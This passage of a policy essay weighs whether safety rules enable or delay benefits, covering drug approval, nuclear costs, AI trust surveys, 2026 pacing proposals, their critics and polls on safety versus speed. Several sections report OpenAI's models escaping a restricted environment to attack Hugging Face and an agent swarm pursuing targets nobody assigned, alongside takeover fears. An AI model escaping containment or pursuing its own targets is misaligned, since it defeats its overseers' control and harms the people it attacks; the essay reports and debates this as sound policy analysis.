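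Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law in a 1973 paper. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year containing a new chemical from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The average fell suddenly, from 44 a year in the last four years before the law took effect to 17 in the next four, so a gradual shortage of ideas is an unlikely explanation. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing ones, fell from 298 a year to 94, but their decline had begun in the late 1950s.

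This is only a comparison of one country before and after a law. The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, and the disaster might have made companies more careful even without the law. The rise in costs does fit Peltzman's account. By the early 1970s, developing a new drug took eight to ten years and more than $10 million, and fewer than 10% of the drugs that had entered human trials since 1962 had reached the market. But counting new drugs means counting a useless drug that the law kept out as a loss.

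Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, argues that approval can also create a market. *Confidence Games* (2010) starts from the problem that people choose among many products that are not all trustworthy, and treats their confidence in the marketplace as a key goal for any institution. As a made-up example, suppose a good drug brings a patient a benefit of 10, a bad one does harm of 8, and doctors cannot tell them apart. If four drugs in ten are good, the average prescription does harm of 0.8, so a sensible doctor prescribes none. If a regulator removes enough bad drugs that eight in ten are good, the average prescription brings a benefit of 6.4.

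In that example, fewer drugs are on sale and more patients take them. Peltzman and Carpenter could therefore both be right, and Peltzman's figures cannot resolve the disagreement because they count drugs, not patients. Carpenter's argument also depends on approval being a reliable sign of quality. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), he traces flaws in American drug review to laws, beginning in 1992, that tried to balance public safety against prompt approval.

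More recent evidence suggests that some approval rules do more harm than good. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after the government made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The gain to consumers outweighed the loss from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The paper also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". That result supports reviewing evidence faster, but not approving vaccines without it, because the vaccine makers still had to run large trials.

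### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the hardest of these cases for the precondition argument, because safety rules may have helped make plants too expensive to build. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* covers an analysis of fifty years of construction data by Jessika Trancik, Jacopo Buongiorno and colleagues. They found that American plants became more expensive even when companies repeated a design, although practice would normally be expected to lower costs. They concluded that changes in safety regulations could account for some of the excess cost. They also blamed designs that were poorly suited to differences between building sites, and recommended using less material and automating more of the construction.

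Comparisons between countries separate the effect of the rules from other causes a little better. In *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin*, a thesis at Aalto University in Finland, Heikkilä found that two features added to a reactor design to satisfy European rules, a second containment shell and a structure to catch molten fuel, explained a significant part of its extra cost. But when Heikkilä compared the same French design at Hinkley Point in Britain and Taishan in China, the prices of labour and materials explained most of the difference. Stable supply chains also shortened the work at Taishan.

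The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* puts much more of the blame on the rules. It also reports that, in the American debate, progressive supporters of nuclear power tend to say regulation has not raised costs much and progressive opponents say it has, yet both groups want to keep the rules as they are.

A defender of the rules could use the survival version of the precondition argument and say that the rules prevented an accident that would have ended the industry. This is very hard to check because no country has built many reactors without such rules. The delay also harmed safety. To the extent that the rules stopped utilities from building reactors, some of the missing electricity came from coal and gas, which pollute the air and warm the climate.

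### Do safeguards make people trust AI, and does trust make them use it?

For AI, the trust version of the argument is that safeguards lead people to trust it, and trust leads them to use it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) provide the largest set of survey answers on the second step in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. With the accounting firm KPMG, they surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In the survey, 66% said they used AI regularly and on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

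Trust has also fallen as use has grown. IT-Online reports that people had become less trusting since an earlier survey of 17 countries, which the researchers ran before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Chatbots became common between the two surveys. People's behaviour also does not always match their doubts. In the same study, 66% said they relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

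In a British survey, however, lack of trust was the most common reason people gave for not using generative AI, as AI News' *Public trust deficit major hurdle for AI growth* (2025) reports. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, and the polling company Ipsos questioned 3,727 adults in May and June 2025. The answers do not show that non-users would start using AI if they trusted it more, since "I don't trust it" is also an easy answer for someone who has no use for it.

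The British survey also found more trust among people who used AI more. Trust may lead people to use AI, but using it may equally lead them to trust it, and a single survey cannot show which comes first. If use comes first, free trials would do more for trust than a new law. The title of the institute's report, *What the UK Thinks About AI: Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption* (2025), implies that trust comes first. Yet one of the institute's main proposals, according to its announcement, *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk*, was a national programme of education and outreach rather than a safety rule.

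The step from safeguards to trust has even less support in these surveys. To test it, researchers could offer people the same AI product, tell a random half that an independent body had inspected it, and record how much each group used it over the next few months. Opinion surveys cannot replace that experiment, because they record what people say about trust without observing how they act after a safeguard is introduced. Even the 66% figure for regular AI use is self-reported.

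Trust may matter more to organisations than to individuals. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses little if the answer is wrong. A hospital that lets AI choose a treatment could harm a patient and face a lawsuit, so it has more reason to wait for an inspection. But the steamboat passengers show that people sometimes accept even serious danger when the alternative is slow or expensive.

### What AI rules have cost

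On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5 that week as a limited version of Mythos 5, a stronger model it had restricted because of cybersecurity fears. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered even the company's own foreign employees, as Chen (2026) notes in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic took both models offline to comply.

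The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the export controls. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the order had not specified any national security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

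The controls lasted 18 days. That delay would matter little for a drug that earns money for twenty years, but it is a tenth of the useful life of an AI model that is replaced after six months. Customers could switch to other companies' models in the meantime, so the public lost less than Anthropic did. It is unclear from the public accounts how serious the vulnerabilities were, and therefore whether the order prevented any harm.

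The thirty-day review in Trump's June order could last longer than the withdrawal did, but it would still have been less disruptive, because a company can plan its release around a review and customers do not lose a product they already rely on.

Companies sometimes delay products because of rules that have little to do with AI safety. Apple released its main AI features in the United States in October 2024 but kept them off iPhones in the European Union for about five months, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The case offers little evidence of how long a safety test would delay a product, and the link to the law relies on Apple's own account of its reasons.

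Complying with a safety rule can cost small developers far more per user than large ones. A $1 million audit, for example, would add one cent per user for a company with 100 million users and $100 per user for a company with 10,000. A rule could therefore keep small competitors out of the market while barely changing the largest developers' prices, unless it exempts small developers or covers only the most powerful models.

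### Which rules have helped

In these cases, rules brought benefits sooner most clearly when a working safety device or test already existed and companies had a reason to wait for one another. Freight brakes are the best example, and the 1852 boiler law is a partial one. In both, the rules mainly brought safety sooner. The evidence that they also brought faster transport or more customers is weak. This fits the modest version of the brakes comparison better than the claim that rules make an industry grow rapidly.

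Requiring approval before sale has probably delayed new drugs, and design requirements have made some nuclear reactors more expensive. Approval can still increase use when buyers cannot judge quality and would otherwise stay away. This is more likely to apply to hospitals and banks choosing AI systems than to people choosing a chatbot. Even for hospitals and banks, approval helps only if it is reliable and comes before the product is out of date.

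## Who makes this argument about AI, and what do opponents answer?

The British government made the precondition argument early, and used it to explain why it was not passing a law. In March 2023 its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* made the trust version of the argument, that unaddressed risks would undermine public trust in AI and that building trust would speed up adoption. The government came to call its position "pro-innovation and pro-safety". Yet the white paper left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five general principles, at first without new legal powers. In a speech that October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a state institute to test advanced models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

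California legislators used the argument to support binding rules, but supporters' emphasis shifted from control to trust between the first bill and the second. State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down completely. The shutdown requirement is about as close to a literal brake as an AI bill has come. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it might curtail innovation that serves the public. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom said that the law builds public trust and that it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry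 thrive. The word "balance" also implies that these two goals sometimes conflict.

### What company leaders promise

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute called for the AI industry to develop a "brake pedal" (MacDailyNews, *Anthropic urges AI industry to develop ‘brake pedal’ as self-improving systems approach*, 2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The company said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development while alignment research caught up (quoted by software developer Manton Reece in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). In that passage, the company describes a way to slow down and does not say that having it would let anyone go faster.

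In July, staff at several AI companies argued in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that to "realize AI's potential", society may need the option to buy time for security measures and stronger oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted over 1,100 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Amodei has also applied the trust version of the argument to his own business. In a November 2026 clip quoted in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), he predicted that cancer and Alzheimer's would be relics within a decade. He said the company that "gets the risks right" would have "the license to operate", because society would trust it to build the benefits. Reece found this the most compelling case he had seen for Anthropic's approach, but suspected that too much gloom would lead people to trust no AI company.

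In August Amodei had described the opposite sequence. He wrote on X that the public's dislike of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that companies could not win trust back with marketing. They would have to deliver benefits first, such as curing cancer. Kahn (2026) describes the post in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Trust and benefits may well reinforce each other, but if a company needs each to get the other, it has no obvious place to start.

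Two events from 2026 support the control version better than these statements do. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted research environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and according to Kahn some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it added controls. Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result. In both cases weak safeguards delayed a developer, so better ones would have saved it time, but only because the companies had decided not to proceed without them.

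### Do Amodei's essays promise speed or accept delay?

Proponents of this argument openly accept delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

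His case for slowing down depends on what developers do with the time. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He argued that alignment research could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before capabilities became critical.

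This is the survival version of the precondition argument, but Amodei gave two reasons why the delay would do less harm. Progress would "still seem fast", he wrote, and if companies coordinated, none would have to sacrifice its commercial position and the United States would keep its lead. The second point addresses the harm to competitors but not to the people waiting for the benefits. Amodei knows that harm well, because his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

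*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, is blunter about the trade-off. Amodei wrote that faster progress "makes the central tradeoffs more acute" and that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, but he was convinced that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models from November until January at the earliest.

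Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that safety and security staff can use the new model during those two weeks, so the wait is meant to give safety research a head start.

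Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the resulting delays with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The figures are medians of very wide distributions. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.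 Both can be right, since a company can lose its place in the race through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

Amodei's last proposal links safety and speed most closely. In September he had considered two ways to pace the whole industry: limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research, or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By November he preferred thresholds. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he did so because they reward companies for making models safer. A cap on computing power slows a company regardless of its safeguards, whereas a threshold lets a company with better safeguards build more capable models.

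Thresholds only work if somebody can tell whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland prefers caps on computing power, and doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements about blocking models while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Leicht (2026) made a broader complaint in the policy essay *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published two weeks before Amodei's second essay. Nobody had settled what "pacing" meant in practice, Leicht wrote, and until somebody did, its supporters would keep claiming benefits that would never appear.

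### Opponents who want fewer rules

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He added that not all safety concerns would be dropped, but he framed the choice as a trade-off, telling governments to give safety less attention and concentrate on the opportunity.

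In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the proposed regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices famous for their queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there faces more federal regulation than an AI company does, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. The restaurant example shows that an industry can survive regulation, but the precondition argument needs evidence that food safety rules brought in the customers, which the example doesn't provide. Kahn also accepted that regulation somewhat limits the number of restaurants.

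Other opponents agree that safety and progress go together but argue that progress comes first. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities, testing safeguards and understanding how models work. He said that holding AI back would limit some risks but also "the tools available to manage those risks". He was answering Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Castro said there was no empirical basis for any such number. He argued that extinction would require a long chain of events in which a system became far more capable, acquired goals that conflict with ours, gained resources, escaped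 detection and overcame every remaining constraint.

Amodei agrees with part of this, calling well-directed AI one of the best defences against careless or malicious AI. Anthropic used its own models for much of the work of finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. His dismissal of a pause in 2023 follows the same logic, since researchers needed better models before they could learn much from them. But Castro's point supports using capable models for safety work, which the 14-day wait allows. To justify keeping the present pace of development as well, Castro would have to show that each new generation of models helps defenders more than it adds to the danger. He makes the much weaker claim that the evidence doesn't establish that more capable AI is inevitably harder to control.

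He also wrote that researchers had documented AI agents behaving unexpectedly "in controlled environments". Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a controlled environment and attacked another company. The incident makes two steps in his argument, escaping containment and acting against people's wishes, harder to call hypothetical, though it does not prove the whole argument. His remedies include better containment and monitoring, so he and Amodei differ mainly over whether developers should wait for them.

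Matthew Petti made a different case for fewer rules in *The ‘AI Safety’ Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Petti argued that openness makes AI safe and that safety rules reduce that openness. According to Petti, fear of superintelligence was leading regulators and industry leaders to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly", and a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public unaware of how far AI had advanced and without the technology to defend against its harmful uses.

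Some rules do pose this danger. A licence that only three companies could afford would concentrate AI and make those companies' claims harder for outsiders to check. Petti's objection is much weaker against rules such as SB 53's, which make companies publish more than they otherwise would. It also assumes that open models help defenders more than attackers. That may be true for many uses, but if it is wrong for a particular model, nobody can recall the released copies.

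American officials have mostly kept to trade-off framing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed the idea in Amodei's September essay within hours, but Nvidia's chief executive dissented. Then, in Parekh's words, "Washington called it a hoax".

### Supporters of a pause or a ban

Other opponents doubt that safety measures will be enough to secure AI's benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei always opens with stories about AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz thinks careful work does solve most problems with today's systems, but he does not think it makes superintelligence acceptably safe. If he is right, anyone who begins with the benefits is assuming the point in dispute.

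The survival version's arithmetic has the same gap. Take the earlier example, in which a safety measure lowers the chance of catastrophe to *q* but costs a share *c* of the benefits. Now let *V* be the value of the benefits and *D* the harm of the catastrophe itself. Building AI with the safety measure is better than never building it only if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*V* > *q* × *D*

If *D* is left out, the right-hand side is zero, and building is always the better choice, however dangerous AI is. People who defend safety rules only as a way to obtain the benefits therefore cannot conclude that stopping would be better unless they also count *D*. If the chance of catastrophe is still 10% after every precaution, and delay does no harm, stopping is better when the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as the benefits would be good.

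In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Sanders had already asked the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a pause. Londoño (2026) objected to that request in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

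The bill's temporary pause fits the survival version of the precondition argument, with a larger *c*, since its supporters could say the world should wait for the benefits until it can have them safely. Lifland takes roughly this view. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, whereas Amodei hopes one or two years would achieve a great deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The bill's other main part, a permanent ban on superintelligence, cannot rest on the survival version because it gives up any benefits that only superintelligence could bring.

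Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, turn the brakes comparison into an objection. If AI is bound to fail at some point, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they do, then safety measures make the eventual disaster worse, just as a rope that is certain to break does more harm the higher it lets someone climb. In a made-up example, a system without safeguards fails early and does 10 units of harm, while one with safeguards fails later and does 100. If the safeguards have some chance of preventing failure permanently, that chance must exceed 90% before they reduce the expected harm.

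The philosophers' conclusion depends heavily on failure being inevitable, which most people working on AI safety would reject. It also leaves out what developers learn from small failures as AI becomes more capable. But anyone who promises that safety measures will make AI advance faster already accepts one of the philosophers' assumptions, and needs to explain why the later failure won't happen.

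Supporters of a ban can also say that people would keep most of the benefits. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement that began by saying innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The usual example of a narrow tool is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has been useful to biologists worldwide, and it cannot plan, write code or break into another company's computers. Hospitals and companies could also get much more out of existing general models.

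This reply works best for benefits that narrow systems have already begun to deliver. It is weaker for the cure of most major diseases within five to ten years, which Amodei expects from far more powerful AI. Nobody knows how much of that narrow tools could achieve. Later benefits also come too late for some people, as they did for Amodei's father. The reply also needs a legal line between the tools people would keep and the systems they would lose. According to the headline of the November article in Reason, the bill would criminalise today's AI. If the "precursor" traits cover current general models, the ban would take away much more than its supporters suggest.

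### Does the argument serve the companies?

A company that says safety makes AI's benefits possible can use that claim both to advertise its product and to ask for regulation. Opponents on the right and critics of the industry both find this suspicious. Vance told the Paris summit that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which would mean frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. According to the subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Reece argued in June that a pause is convenient for a company whose revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still.

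Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. He said that whether a regulation helped or harmed depended on its content. Pointing to specific rules is a better answer than declaring good intentions, because anyone can check the text of a bill. But such exemptions do not help a middle-sized rival that has just crossed the threshold and must meet the same requirements as Anthropic.

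The second essay contains some requests that are hard to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company's internal training runs as well as its releases, which Parekh describes as close to a licence to train. He opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further, and, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says that complying with regulation "should not protect AI companies from liability". A company seeking federal protection from state laws and lawsuits would ask for the opposite. But he also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, and such thresholds suit a company that already spends heavily on safety, so his preference could be both sincere and profitable. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost it much, although one morning's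 price is weak evidence.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf doesn't think sincerity settles the matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote more sharply that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the share sale.

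In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, access similar to an employee's, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's most useful objection was that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. One reason Amodei gave for wanting outsiders was that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as a concession that a report's length doesn't prove it is complete.

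By November, Amodei was asking Congress to make such evaluators mandatory and to back them with the power to block a model. If Congress agrees, that would answer much of Karpf's objection. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing shared limits on AI capabilities that would be raised only as safeguards are proven. This is a nearly pure form of the precondition argument. According to Parekh, they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement.

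## Do people put safety or innovation first when they must choose?

When pollsters ask people to choose between making AI safe and developing it quickly, most choose safety. This is awkward for advocates of the precondition argument, who want to persuade people that no choice is necessary. If most people already accept slower progress in return for safety, denying the trade-off may win few new supporters. It may also mean giving up the popular claim that safety is worth a delay for the claim that safety causes no delay, which people may doubt.

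### An experiment in seven countries

The most careful study of this choice is a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Three features of the proposals varied at random. The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Before each set of three comparisons, people read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

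People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either of the other two features. It was similar in all three fields: 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare.

When people chose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, they favored safety by more than the overall gap of 12.5 points. The survey never paired two identical proposals, so three-sevenths of the pairs shared the same purpose, and those pairs add nothing to the gap. In the remaining four-sevenths, the gap must therefore have been 12.5 × 7/4, or about 22 points, which means roughly 61% chose safety and 39% chose innovation. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each country.

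| Country | Advantage of safety proposals | Share choosing safety when purposes differed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 points | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 points | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 points | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 points | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 points | 58% |
| India | 3.0 points | 53% |
| China | 1.3 points | 51% |

The preference for safety was weak in India and close to zero in China, and neither result was statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the samples to match the population. Both were significant without the weights, so people in the two countries probably prefer safety slightly. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may want technology-driven growth more than people elsewhere do.

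People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg measured it by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's duty to provide for people, so their result does not rule out differences between parties in a particular country.

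Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was weaker among elites, defined as people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. The advantage of safety proposals was 8.5 points smaller among the 1,632 elite respondents than among the 6,446 people with none of the three traits. This matters to advocates because legislators and executives are more like the elites. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it pools all seven countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, against about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. Some of the gap may therefore reflect where the elite respondents lived rather than their social position.

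Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Proposals aimed at safety scored only 0.22 points higher than those aimed at innovation, and both kinds averaged above the midpoint, so most people who chose safety were probably not rejecting innovation. Every option was a proposal to regulate AI, so choosing innovation did not mean rejecting regulation.

### Polls that name a price

Ordinary polls usually produce larger majorities for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition, asked American adults what the government should prioritise. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose keeping safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, "even if it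 means reducing" such rules, and 11% were unsure. The safety option was chosen by 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

The majority was smaller in a June 2026 poll of 1,033 registered voters by the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026). The firm asked voters which of two statements came closer to their view, "even if neither is exactly right". Some 68% said the United States needed to "move carefully on AI so we can understand and manage its risks". Another 25% wanted it to move quickly "so we can lead the world and secure its benefits".

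In the Gallup question, choosing speed meant accepting weaker safety rules. The Narrative Strategies question presented world leadership and AI's benefits as results of speed and mentioned no downside. That could explain why speed did better in the Narrative Strategies poll, although the two polls also differed in their samples and dates. Its wording comes close to reversing the precondition argument, because it links the benefits to speed and gives only the risks as a reason for caution. Even with this wording, Republicans chose caution by 62% to 33%.

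Other forced choices produced similar majorities. Fox News (2026) found that 80% of registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting public interests first, while 19% favoured promoting innovation. Support for protection rose from 66% among voters under 30 to 88% among those 65 and over. In a poll covered by Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

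Some surveys instead ask people whether they agree with a single statement. The think tank Carnegie California surveyed 1,601 Californians in June and July 2025. In its *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 53% strongly agreed that safety should be prioritised over innovation and 3% strongly disagreed. Strong agreement was higher among Democrats (60%) than Republicans (46%), and among White respondents (62%) than Hispanic (47%) or Black respondents (43%). Most Californians also considered AI important to the country's economic growth, so they were not choosing safety because they thought AI had no benefits.

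The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, polled 1,928 adults in Britain in late 2025. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) reports that 89% agreed that AI products and services should stay off the market "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". This standard is very demanding because no developer can prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe in every use.

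The institute also asked whether people agreed with an opposing statement, that keeping up with other countries on AI was important "even if this means lighter rules", and 38% did. Since 89% and 38% add up to 127%, at least 27% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Some may have agreed with whatever the interviewers put to them, a common problem with agree-or-disagree questions. Others may want both and see no need to choose.

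Americans seem more willing to accept a disadvantage in international competition. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI regulation even when told that the country might lose its lead to China.

These questions don't specify how long the delay would be or which benefits would come later. A respondent could take "even if this slows things down" to mean a month's wait for a better chatbot or a five-year wait for a cancer drug. In terms of the survival version of the precondition argument, the answers show that most people would give up some share of the benefits for safety, but not how large a share.

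### What happens when people can choose both?

People who see safety measures as the precondition for AI's benefits reject the trade-off built into a question that sets safety against innovation. Neither answer to the Gallup question fits their view, but they would presumably choose the safety rules, so the 80% includes both people who accept a delay and people who don't expect one. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise chose features involving goals they considered "difficult to attain simultaneously", and did not include a proposal with both purposes.

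In the Gallup poll, 80% preferred safety rules to speed and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views. An advocate could tell these people that the two goals are compatible, which they may welcome more than being asked to give one up.

The centre-left think tank Third Way came closer to offering the combination directly in a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted with the polling firm GBAO. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution* that voters choosing between competing approaches preferred a middle path that managed the risks and promoted the benefits. Her memo gives neither the wording nor the percentages for that choice, so the size of the preference is unclear.

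Whittaker reports that 76% agreed that the country needed national standards that protected people from harm while maintaining American leadership in AI. A larger share, 84%, supported safety standards for the most powerful models when the question didn't mention leadership. The questions differed too much for a strict comparison, but the results don't suggest that adding a promise of progress makes safety standards more popular.

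AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports on an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in six countries. Respondents could choose three things that AI regulation should protect, so they could choose innovation without giving up safety. Human rights came first in every country, followed overall by economic well-being and national security. Technological innovation ranked lower, though it was a fairly common choice in Japan, South Africa and the United States.

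Opinion changes most when a poll offers regulation as an alternative to a ban. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, shows that when the choice was between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, support for the ban fell to 21%, and 66% chose the standards.

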